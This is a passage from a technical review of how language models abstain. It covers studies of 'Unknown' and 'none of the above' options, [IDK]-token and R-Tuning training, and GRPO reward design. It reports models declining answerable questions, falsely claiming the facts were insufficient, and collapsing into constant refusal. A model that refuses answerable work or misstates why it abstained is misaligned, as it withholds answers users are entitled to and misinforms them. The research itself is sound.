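Adding a fallback is worthwhile if most of the low-probability answers that the model still gives are wrong. High-probability abstentions are a drawback of the option, since its mere presence can make models decline questions they could answer. DeepSeek declined about 42% of the questions on which it had a confidence of 0.80, and if that score was well calibrated, it would have answered four out of five of them correctly. For such questions, the system could show the answer from the run without the option, though this requires a second call.

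## When the option makes models decline questions they can answer

An abstention option can make a model answer fewer questions correctly, even when the prompt doesn't urge caution. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, measured this effect by giving models the same questions with and without an extra "Unknown" choice. They call it abstention inflation when a model picks "Unknown" on a question that has a definite answer.

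### True/false questions with an "Unknown" choice

The test used 1,000 true/false questions about whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts. Half came from FLD, a set of computer-generated puzzles that take up to 20 steps of deduction, and half from FOLIO, which has shorter problems in ordinary language. The models, all from 2026, could write out their reasoning before answering. Each share of wrong answers in the table is 100% minus the shares of right answers and abstentions.

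| Questions | Model | Right, no option | Right, with option | "Unknown" | Wrong, no option | Wrong, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 21.6% | 4.6% |
| FLD | GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 38.1% | 7.4% |
| FLD | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 23.5% | 7.3% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
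| FOLIO | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| FOLIO | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 12.0% | 5.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the questions. The paper concentrates on these losses, but wrong answers also fell, from about 21% of all questions to 6%. If the option never turned a wrong answer into a right one, capture is about 0.71, retention 0.75 and *J* 0.46, which is far better than random abstention.

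The figures may not apply to the public versions of these models. A partner company hosted the models on its own computers, and Ling and colleagues warn that this made their performance very different.

The same models rarely used the option on 2,000 four-choice questions about science, medicine, logic and general knowledge. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any question set. Relabelling the true/false choices as A, B and C made little difference, so the labels don't explain the difference between the two question types.

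The instructions might explain why the models over-abstained more on FLD than on the four-choice questions. The FLD prompt listed the possible answers as "true, false, or undetermined", which implied that some conclusions might be undetermined, while the four-choice prompt only gained a line reading "E. Unknown". Models can over-abstain on four-choice questions too if the prompt suggests that there may be no answer. Kumaran and colleagues used such a prompt, and most of their models declined many questions, although all of them were answerable.

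### Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean"

To test whether the meaning of "Unknown" mattered, Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Cerulean" or "Triangular". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", differing by at most 6.2 percentage points for any model and question set. In one response, the model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Synonyms such as "Indeterminate" made no significant difference, and moving the option to first or second place changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points.

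The researchers infer that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever its wording. But they left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the instruction to judge whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". A model that judged it undetermined could sensibly guess that "Cerulean", the only label left, was the right answer. The test shows that the label hardly matters when the instruction already supplies its meaning, but not that models would pick a meaningless word if the prompt didn't mention uncertainty.

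### Claims that the question was unanswerable

Ling and colleagues then asked the models why they had abstained. The models could reply that the question had been too difficult for them or that the facts were insufficient for anyone to answer it. They gave insufficient facts as the reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer.

This suggests that the models used "Unknown" to mean that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, rather than to signal uncertainty about the answer. If so, many of the abstentions were reasoning errors. Removing the option also makes the task easier, because a model that has to choose between "True" and "False" can infer that the facts prove one or the other. If it finds no proof that the conclusion is true, "False" becomes a good guess.

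In one FLD example, the task is to decide whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from the facts. GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts into a proof when it didn't have the option. With the option, it answered "Unknown" after finding no fact that directly stated one of the intermediate steps, and didn't try to derive that step from the other facts.

The researchers argue that the models often reach the right conclusion in their reasoning and then override it. To test this, they used a small language model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to identify the label each reasoning trace supported. When the "I don't know" option was added, the share of traces for which this small model did not identify the correct label rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%, while accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

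However, this argument depends on the traces that ended in "Unknown." Of those, 40.6% pointed to the right label and 37.4% to the opposite one. The paper's appendix acknowledges that this split is statistically indistinguishable from chance and that the trace readings alone don't establish that the right answer was retained.

A FOLIO example shows how hard such traces are to classify. The premises imply that Jack is human, and that he is either a human or a phone, so the statement that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this trace as having reached "False". But the model had shown only that the statement didn't follow from the premises, which is also true of undetermined statements. It never ruled out that Jack was a phone.

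### The layer-by-layer probe

The other evidence for an override comes from a logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer. The result shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. Ling and colleagues used it on three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, and asked for one-word answers without reasoning. They measured the log-probability of "UNKNOWN" relative to the other two labels, with and without the option in the prompt.

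The option raised this value at the final layer by 11.7 in the version trained on examples of instructions and responses, by 5.4 in the base model, and by 0.6 in a version trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the increase came in the last eight of 33 layers.

Some rise is expected, since one prompt lists "UNKNOWN" as a valid answer and the other doesn't. To show that late layers override a correct answer, the researchers would also have to find that answer in the middle layers. They didn't look for it directly, but they name this as a next step. The probe also distinguished poorly between abstentions and errors. In the instruction-trained version, the log-probability of "UNKNOWN" differed by only about 1 between questions the model abstained on and questions it got wrong without the option.

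### Whether the abstentions were mistakes

The strongest evidence that models decline questions they can answer comes from rerunning the declined questions without the option. The models got about 66% of them right, above the 50% expected from guessing. They averaged 79% on all the questions without the option and 91% on the questions they chose to answer, so they did tend to decline harder questions.

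The 66% probably overstates the share of declined questions that the models would have answered correctly the first time. The rerun used a follow-up message that told the model to avoid mistakes and said the question could be solved by reasoning, so it was in effect a second attempt with a hint. In the first table, accuracy fell by 19.8 points when the models abstained on 34.5% of questions, which puts the share at roughly 57%.

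Whether the models should have answered depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a 1-point penalty, the threshold is 0.50, and answering questions with a 66% success rate earns an average of 0.32 points each, so the models should answer. With a 3-point penalty, the threshold is 0.75 and answering loses an average of 0.36 points per question, so they should abstain. The lower estimate of 57% leads to the same conclusions. On a true/false question that has an answer, the more likely choice has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a penalty of 1 point or less never justifies abstaining.

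Results varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-nano lost more accuracy on FLD than any other model, but its success rate in the rerun was only 52.5%, no better than guessing, so many of the right answers it lost were probably lucky guesses. At the other extreme, one combination of model and question set reached 83.4%, so those abstentions were a mistake even at a threshold of 0.75.

The same average can arise in different ways, which a single rerun can't distinguish. Ling and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or has a 50% chance of guessing it, which implies that it knew 32% of the declined answers, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. A good confidence score could then identify those questions and let the system answer them. But the models might instead have had about a 66% chance of answering each declined question correctly, in which case no score could improve the selection.

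So the option does carry information about which answers are unreliable. But that doesn't make the models' threshold for declining sensible, because the prompt included no penalty for wrong answers and the success rate on declined questions varied from 52.5% to 83.4%. Telling a user that the facts are insufficient is still misinformation, however harmful a wrong answer would have been.

Dropping the option isn't a general solution either. On 600 further questions whose conclusions were undetermined, the models correctly chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, and without that option they would have got all 600 wrong.

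### Difficulty, instruction tuning and model size

Abstention rose with the number of steps in the proof (correlation 0.32), but it could exceed 20% even on questions that took one to three steps. When Ling and colleagues asked the declined questions three more times, the models chose "Unknown" all three times on 66% of them. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased abstention by at most 7.4 points.

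Comparisons between raw and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 point to instruction tuning as one cause of false abstention. In the two smallest sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and false abstention, and on FLD each point of accuracy gained came with roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. The researchers suggest that training rewards "I don't know" equally whether a question is unanswerable or merely difficult.

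The gap in abstention between the tuned and raw models nearly closed at the two largest sizes, 26 and 31 billion parameters. It narrowed both because larger tuned models abstained less and because larger raw models abstained more.

Larger models can still overuse the option when they have to answer without reasoning. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 204 FOLIO problems written as logical formulas, with instructions to answer "Unknown" only when the premises left both true and false possible. GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown" on 41.5% of the problems whose correct answer was true or false, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 72.6%. *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (2026) reports that 64.4% of all errors across five logic benchmarks came from labelling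 true or false statements "Unknown".

Huang and colleagues recover some of these answers by asking the model about both the statement and its negation. If one reply is "True" or "False", it determines the other. When a reply is "Unknown", they ask again and require the model to name the missing premise. If both replies are still "Unknown", they ask two yes-or-no questions without the "Unknown" option and accept the result only if exactly one answer is yes.

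| Model | Method | Right | "Unknown" on decidable problems | "Unknown" on undetermined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | one call | 63.7% | 41.5% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | negation check | 68.1% | 36.3% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | one call | 42.2% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | negation check | 49.0% | 53.3% | 69.6% |

The check took four to five calls per problem. It caused no additional errors by GPT-5.2 on undetermined problems, but it led Claude to give wrong verdicts on eight more of them. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the check with using the same number of calls for repeated samples.

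### The opposite failure with "none of the above"

Models tend to use "none of the above" too little. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions. Accuracy hardly changed when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, but it typically fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" replaced the right one. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 60.3%. The losses were smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and then see that it isn't listed.

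How attractive the other options are to a model seems to matter most. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), "none of the above" was the only correct choice in every list. Models selected it in 93% to 100% of lists filled with random choices, but in only 7% to 37% of lists of plausible wrong choices from a set of legal cases. In an extreme case from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was right only 3.2% of the time because it preferred the names of well-known entities.

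Reasoning models seem somewhat more likely to choose the option. According to *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), they more often reason that a question with this option is a trick, though they still rarely pick "none of the above" when another choice is correct.

This may help explain why Ling and colleagues' four-choice questions were hardly affected. A list of names or facts usually contains something that looks right, whereas "True" and "False" look equally plausible until the model has worked out the proof.

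Wording also matters more here than in the "Cerulean" test. Tam and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 32% with "None of the above" but 13% with "Answer not found". Madhusudhan and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on Carnatic music questions with a merged "I don't know/none of the above" option. Warnings about mistakes raised the model's use of that option from 33% to 62% when the right answer was missing, but lowered its accuracy from 48% to 38% when the right answer was there.

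### Medical questions and irrelevant documents

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, added an abstention option to medical exam questions and, separately, deleted details essential to the answer. They measured uncertainty by how many choices a model must list to include the right one 90% of the time. For most models, adding the option increased this number more than deleting the details did. Machcha and colleagues see this as a reason to provide the option. But if a model is less certain about a complete question with the option than about one missing key facts, its uncertainty depends on the format as well as the evidence. Some of the increase may also occur simply because the option is one more choice the model can list.

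Irrelevant documents can have a similar effect in systems that search for information before answering. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, selected questions that Qwen-2.5-7B could usually answer from memory. It refused none of them when it had no documents, which is nearly automatic given how they chose the questions, but it refused 35.5% when it had ten irrelevant documents. When one of the ten was relevant, it again refused none.

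A confidence threshold made this worse, because the irrelevant documents had also distorted the confidence scores. The untrained model's refusal rate on these questions reached 77%. Zhou and colleagues reduced it to 28% by first measuring the model's uncertainty without the documents and applying the threshold only if the model didn't seem to know the answer.

### One line that raised abstention from 20% to 91%

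On open questions, a few words in the prompt can cause far more over-abstention than in the logic tests, as with Llama's response to plain permission on PopQA. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions, using a prompt that stated a 75% threshold. Adding one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Adding a line that only asked for a short reply instead lowered it to 9%. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

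Many of these abstentions were reasonable, because the models knew little. One version abstained on 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50%, and when forced to answer those questions, it got only 32% right. But across the 12 versions, the line discarded many usable answers. Moon compared it with a program that makes the model answer, then asks it in a new conversation whether the answer is correct. The program uses the probability of "yes", recalibrated on graded questions, as the confidence score.

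| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Accuracy among answers | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 5 |
| 50% | answer first, then threshold | 46% | 71% | 18 |
| 75% | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 3 |
| 75% | answer first, then threshold | 17% | 82% | 5 |

The points use the penalty that matches each threshold. The program was clearly better at the lower threshold, mainly because it answered more questions, while the difference at 75% was within the margin of error. The program also depends on suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

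### Checks for false abstention

A developer can look for these problems with a few hundred questions that have known answers:

1. **Rerun the declined questions without the option.** Use a new conversation and a neutral prompt, not a follow-up that urges the model to try harder. Compare the share it gets right with the system's threshold. If 66 out of 100 are right, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, which is enough to separate thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75. Several reruns per question will show whether the model knows some of the answers reliably or is unsure about all of them.
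2. **Replace the option with a nonsense word.** Run one version with the original instruction and another that removes every mention of "undetermined", "unsure" or "unknown". If the model picks "Cerulean" often only in the first version, it is responding to the instruction. If it does so in both, the extra choice itself is attracting answers.
3. **Separate the two meanings of the option.** *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses one instruction for when the model is unsure and another for when none of the choices is correct. A developer can go further and offer both as separate options, which would show whether the model is reporting doubt or making a claim about the question.
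4. **Ask for the answer first and the decision second.** The first call offers no way out. The second shows the model its answer and asks whether to give it to the user or abstain, as in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). One version of that paper's prompt warns that some questions have no correct answer, which a developer should leave out unless it is true.

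A developer can also use the last check as the finished system. It requires a second call, but every abstention has a stored answer that the developer can grade, so false abstentions are easy to count. *Second Guess* (2026) treats this two-step method and a one-step "I don't know" choice as separate baselines, and a developer should likewise run both on the same questions.

A model may decide poorly whether to abstain if it makes that decision alone. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain changed their behaviour very little. It is safer to have a program compare a calibrated score with a threshold, and to keep the model's own choice for comparison.

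## Training a model to say "I don't know"

Prompting rarely gives a model a reliable threshold for saying "I don't know", so some researchers train the model to abstain instead. This training requires access to the model's weights, and afterward the model may fail to answer questions it used to get right.

### The [IDK] token

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position puts all the probability on the token that actually comes next. To teach a model to use [IDK], Cohen and colleagues change this target. When the model's most probable token is wrong, they move a share λ of the target from the right token to [IDK]. The loss is

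$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{right}} - \lambda\log p_{\text{IDK}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

where *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the model's most probable token. The factor of ½ ensures that [IDK] never gets a larger share of the target than the right token.

If the model continues the earlier example, "Paris is the capital of", with probabilities of 0.50 for "Germany", 0.20 for "France" and 0.01 for [IDK], then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.20/0.50), or 0.30. The target is therefore 0.70 for "France" and 0.30 for [IDK]. Training pushes each token's logit in proportion to its target minus its probability, which is −0.50 for "Germany", +0.50 for "France" and +0.29 for [IDK]. "Germany" therefore loses probability, and more than a third of the upward push goes to [IDK].

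The paper calls λ an uncertainty factor, but λ measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the model's top prediction, not how low the probabilities are. If "Germany" had a probability of 0.05 and "France" 0.04, λ would be only 0.10, although the model would be much less sure. Confident mistakes therefore cause the largest shift, so in principle the method can catch errors that a probability threshold would miss.

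When the model's top token is right, λ is 0 and the loss includes an extra term, −log(1 − *p*<sub>IDK</sub>), which discourages false abstentions.

A model can learn to give [IDK] more probability than any other token, even though the training target never gives it more than the correct token. This is probably because the correct token changes from question to question while [IDK] stays the same. If the model can't tell a hundred obscure people apart, it gives each birthday a tiny share of its probability but can give [IDK] up to half.

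The method needs no labelled questions. Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about a billion tokens of general text, then tested it by having it complete five sets of factual sentences. In the table, precision is the percentage of the model's answers that were right, and recall is the percentage of all questions that it answered correctly.

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | Average precision, five sets | Average recall, five sets |
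|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| First-token threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| Agreement between samples | 68.5 | 52.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 73.1 | 44.3 |
| [IDK] training | 72.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 76.4 | 44.6 |

[IDK] training cut the share of answers that were wrong from about 50% to 24%, but it also lost about 12% of the right answers, and 42% on PopQA. The trained model clearly beat the fallback based on the first token's probability. It was only slightly better than checking whether sampled answers agree, except on PopQA, so a developer could get most of the benefit without training by sampling several answers to every question and comparing them.

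Training on the same text with the ordinary loss hardly changed the model's accuracy, which rules out the extra text as the cause. The trained model also summarised documents almost as well as before. In a sample of 200 responses without the right answer, 68.5% repeated the original model's mistake and 9% were to questions the original model had answered correctly.

Without the cap and the extra term, the model learned to predict [IDK] almost everywhere. Even with both, training also failed for the two smallest models, which have 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for [IDK] was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. At the worst point, the 160-million-parameter model got no predictions right.

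### Later uses of the token

*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that [IDK] training made a model's internal signals of uncertainty better at predicting whether an answer would be right, and that these signals peaked in earlier layers. Instruction tuning had a similar effect. A developer could therefore use [IDK] training to improve a separate error detector, even without letting the model output the token.

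*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) adds an <IDK> token after the answer instead of replacing the answer with it. The researchers sample five answers to each training question. If all five are wrong, they add the token to the end of the correct answer, as in "Glasgow, Scotland <IDK>". At inference, the model writes its best answer first, and the application can hide that answer if the token follows. False abstentions are easy to count because the withheld answers can still be graded.

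The token's position also affected how well the model did. With the token at the end, its probability stayed near zero until the model had written most of its response. The researchers trained another version with the token at the start, which had to decide before writing an answer, and it did worse overall.

The token still lowered accuracy. When the training questions were weighted the same way but the token was left out, average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 39.2% for a Llama model and from 40.0% to 41.2% for a Qwen model, both with about 3 billion parameters. The paper also compares its method with SEAL, which moves probability to a refusal token at each step, much as Cohen and colleagues do. SEAL was about four points less accurate on unfamiliar question sets, but its scoring counted every response containing the refusal token as wrong, so the comparison favours the appended token.

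### R-Tuning and supervised refusals

Supervised refusal training uses ordinary questions and answers. *R-Tuning* (2023) follows a simple recipe:

1. Ask the model the training questions and grade its answers.
2. Keep the correct answer as the target wherever the model was right.
3. For the other questions, make the target a refusal, or add an expression of doubt to the correct answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

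The main version of *R-Tuning* adds the doubt to the correct answer, so the model can still learn from every answer. The researchers also tested a version that replaces the answer with a refusal such as "I do not know the answer". The model trained this way declined a very large share of unanswerable questions, while the raw and ordinarily tuned models rarely declined them.

The labels describe the model as it was before training, so training can make them outdated. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) shows this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned only on questions that it already answered correctly and confidently. After the fine-tuning, the model gave a higher share of right answers on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong. A refusal label on such a question can teach the model to decline something it has become able to answer. Regrading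 the questions partway through training should reduce this problem, but it requires another round of sampling.

Refusals can also spread to subjects that weren't in the training data, so testing only on the trained subjects can miss most of the damage. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025), R-Tuning on one set of factual questions lowered a Llama model's share of right answers on that set from 48.8% to 40.5%. The share fell further on two sets the model hadn't trained on, from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA and from 65.3% to 14.6% on a set of science questions.

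Safety refusals can add to the problem. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught models knowledge refusals and safety refusals in sequence. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and correct factual answers, while teaching knowledge refusals first preserved both.

The appended-token method gives more weight to questions the model knows, in order to reduce false abstentions. The paper reports that in its three main tests, R-Tuning falsely abstained on 44% to 75% of the questions the model answered correctly, compared with 4% to 22% for the new method. The comparison is less one-sided on capture and retention, which can be calculated from the published rates.

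| Questions | Method | Capture | Retention | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| HaluEval (general) | appended token | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| MedQA (medicine) | appended token | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| SciQ (science) | appended token | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

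The appended token helped the model choose which questions to abstain on in the first two sets, but on SciQ the rate of false abstention fell because the model abstained less in general.

### How ordinary reinforcement training reduces abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. Most studies of abstention use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples several responses to each question and calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

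The usual reward for factual or mathematical questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as in accuracy scoring. An abstention therefore never scores above the average of the responses sampled for the same question. It equals the average if no response is right and falls below it otherwise. In *TruthRL* (2025), this reward quickly pushed abstention to nearly zero, while a reward that also penalised errors kept it at a meaningful level.

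In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained without unanswerable questions declined only 4.4% of them, down from 9.4% before any training. It became more accurate on answerable questions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. They cite earlier work that called the drop in abstention the "hallucination tax" of reinforcement training, in which models invent missing conditions to complete an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that training models to reason lowered their abstention recall.

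The choice of reward also matters when wrong answers lose points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* summarises earlier experiments in which researchers trained Qwen3-14B with each kind of reward. Under a scoring rule that penalised wrong answers, the version trained with a penalty scored higher than the other version, by about 17 points per 100 questions on TriviaQA and 31 on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries.

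### The reward for abstaining as a threshold

The common alternative gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for abstaining. By the threshold formula for external fallbacks, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. If *r* is 0, the threshold is 50%.

GRPO produces the same threshold. Suppose the reward for abstaining is *r* = 0, and that two of eight responses to a question are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and become more probable. If four are right and two are wrong, the average is +0.25 and the abstentions become less probable. The effect reverses when half of the attempted answers are right.

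*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied *r* for two small models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion. It used four-choice medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA and added "I don't know" as a fifth choice. Every question has an answer, so the only unknowns are facts the model doesn't know.

| *r* | Threshold | Granite: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: right | Wrong | Abstained |
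|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

At *r* = −0.5, the threshold is no higher than the 25% chance that a random guess is correct, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, Granite stopped answering, while Qwen's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 29% to 18%. The paper's abstract recommends rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3, but that range includes the value at which Granite stopped answering. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

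On open-ended maths problems, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain, because the untrained model almost never wrote "I don't know" and so gave few abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues added a supervised warm-up, replacing a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". Before training, Granite got 46% of the problems right and 54% wrong. After the warm-up and reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

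The model trained with *r* = −0.25 and no warm-up was more reliable than the one with the random warm-up, even though it answered every question. It got 34% wrong and 66% right, while 43% of the answers from the model with the random warm-up were wrong. The model with an R-Tuning warm-up did worse still, getting 21% of the questions right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues think the R-Tuning warm-up contained too many refusals, about 60%, for the later training to undo.

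### Rewarding each answer or each question

A fixed reward treats all wrong answers alike, so other designs are meant to use more of the information in the samples. An and Xu's semantic confidence reward applies to each answer separately. The model writes an answer and labels it "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. The program samples ten responses per question and groups the answers by meaning. A response earns the confidence reward if it is labeled "sure" and its group has at least five members, or if it is labeled "unsure" and its group has fewer. Separate rewards for correct answers and proper formatting discourage the model from repeating one wrong answer.

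An and Xu tested this on unknown facts. On TriviaQA, which wasn't in the training data, the Llama model's share of right answers fell from 68.4% to 61.7% with the new reward and to 26.3% with R-Tuning. If neither method taught the model any TriviaQA answers, one can estimate from the published scores that the new reward prevented about half of the wrong answers and R-Tuning about three quarters, for a *J* of about 0.40 and 0.12 respectively. The losses were larger on a set of Google queries, where right answers fell from 37.1% to 21.7%. The confidence reward also rewards the model for being sure of any mistake that it makes in at least five samples.

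*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the signal for each question. It keeps the rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p* is the share of attempted answers that were right. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, *p* is 1/6, and the adjustment raises each abstention's advantage from about 0.7 to about 1.4. The added term is zero when *p* is 0.5, so it strengthens the signal without moving the threshold.

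They first tried changing the reward. That also raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakened the signal for the rare right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Adjusting the advantage afterwards avoids this.

*TIAR* trains on 656 questions with known answers, many of which the model doesn't know, but tests mainly on AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions. It measures abstention F1, which combines precision and recall. The method beat the unadjusted reward on 17 of 31 question sets, about what chance would produce if the two were equally good. The abstract reports the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the main table, which has one question set per category, *TIAR* leads or ties for first on only two of the six with Llama and three with Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run, which took about 107 GPU-hours.

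### Abstain-R1 and missing information

Abstain-R1 is a 3-billion-parameter model that Liang and colleagues trained for unanswerable questions, such as a maths problem with an undefined variable. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Leaving out a reward for correct formatting, the rewards are:

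| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without identifying what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", identifying what is missing | −1 | 1 |

On an answerable question, abstaining gets a lower reward than a wrong answer. This design therefore encourages the model to guess when it doesn't know a fact, and the model should abstain only if it thinks the question has no answer. If it would be right half the time on an answerable version and could identify the missing information, abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60%. If it couldn't identify the missing information, the threshold would be 83%.

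The trained model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained the problem on 55.1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and false abstentions were nearly unchanged at 20.4%. Without the penalty for false abstention, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

Much of this improvement was possible without training. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the original 3-billion-parameter model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable questions was lower, at 50.4%. A 32-billion-parameter model with the same examples declined 66.2% and answered 70.8% of answerable questions correctly. Training is therefore most attractive when the system has to use a small model.

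### Collapse into constant abstention

Granite's complete refusal at *r* = 0.3 is an example of a more general problem. If all the sampled responses to a question abstain, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even if it could have answered correctly.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that has almost stopped answering can hardly learn to start again. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. The training signal that changes *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001.

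Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers expect this penalty to prevent such drift, but its effect on *p* is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), just as the reward's is, so both weaken together as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

In this analysis, training on hard questions can teach a model to abstain on easy ones too if three conditions hold. Answering everything must lose points on average, the model must be able to choose to abstain during training, and the same mechanism must decide whether to answer different questions. As the model abstains more, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress.

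The first condition fits Jha and colleagues' results on the medical questions. Granite got 46.8% right when it had to answer, which is below the 50% and 65% thresholds, and it abstained on most or all questions at both. Qwen got 67.5% right, above all four thresholds, and never collapsed. The condition explains the maths results less well. After the R-Tuning warm-up, Granite abstained on 81% of problems at *r* = −0.25, although the original model got about half of them right and the threshold was 37.5%.

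GRPO creates another problem because it usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. When answers are rare, any penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold becomes 50% whatever the developer intended.

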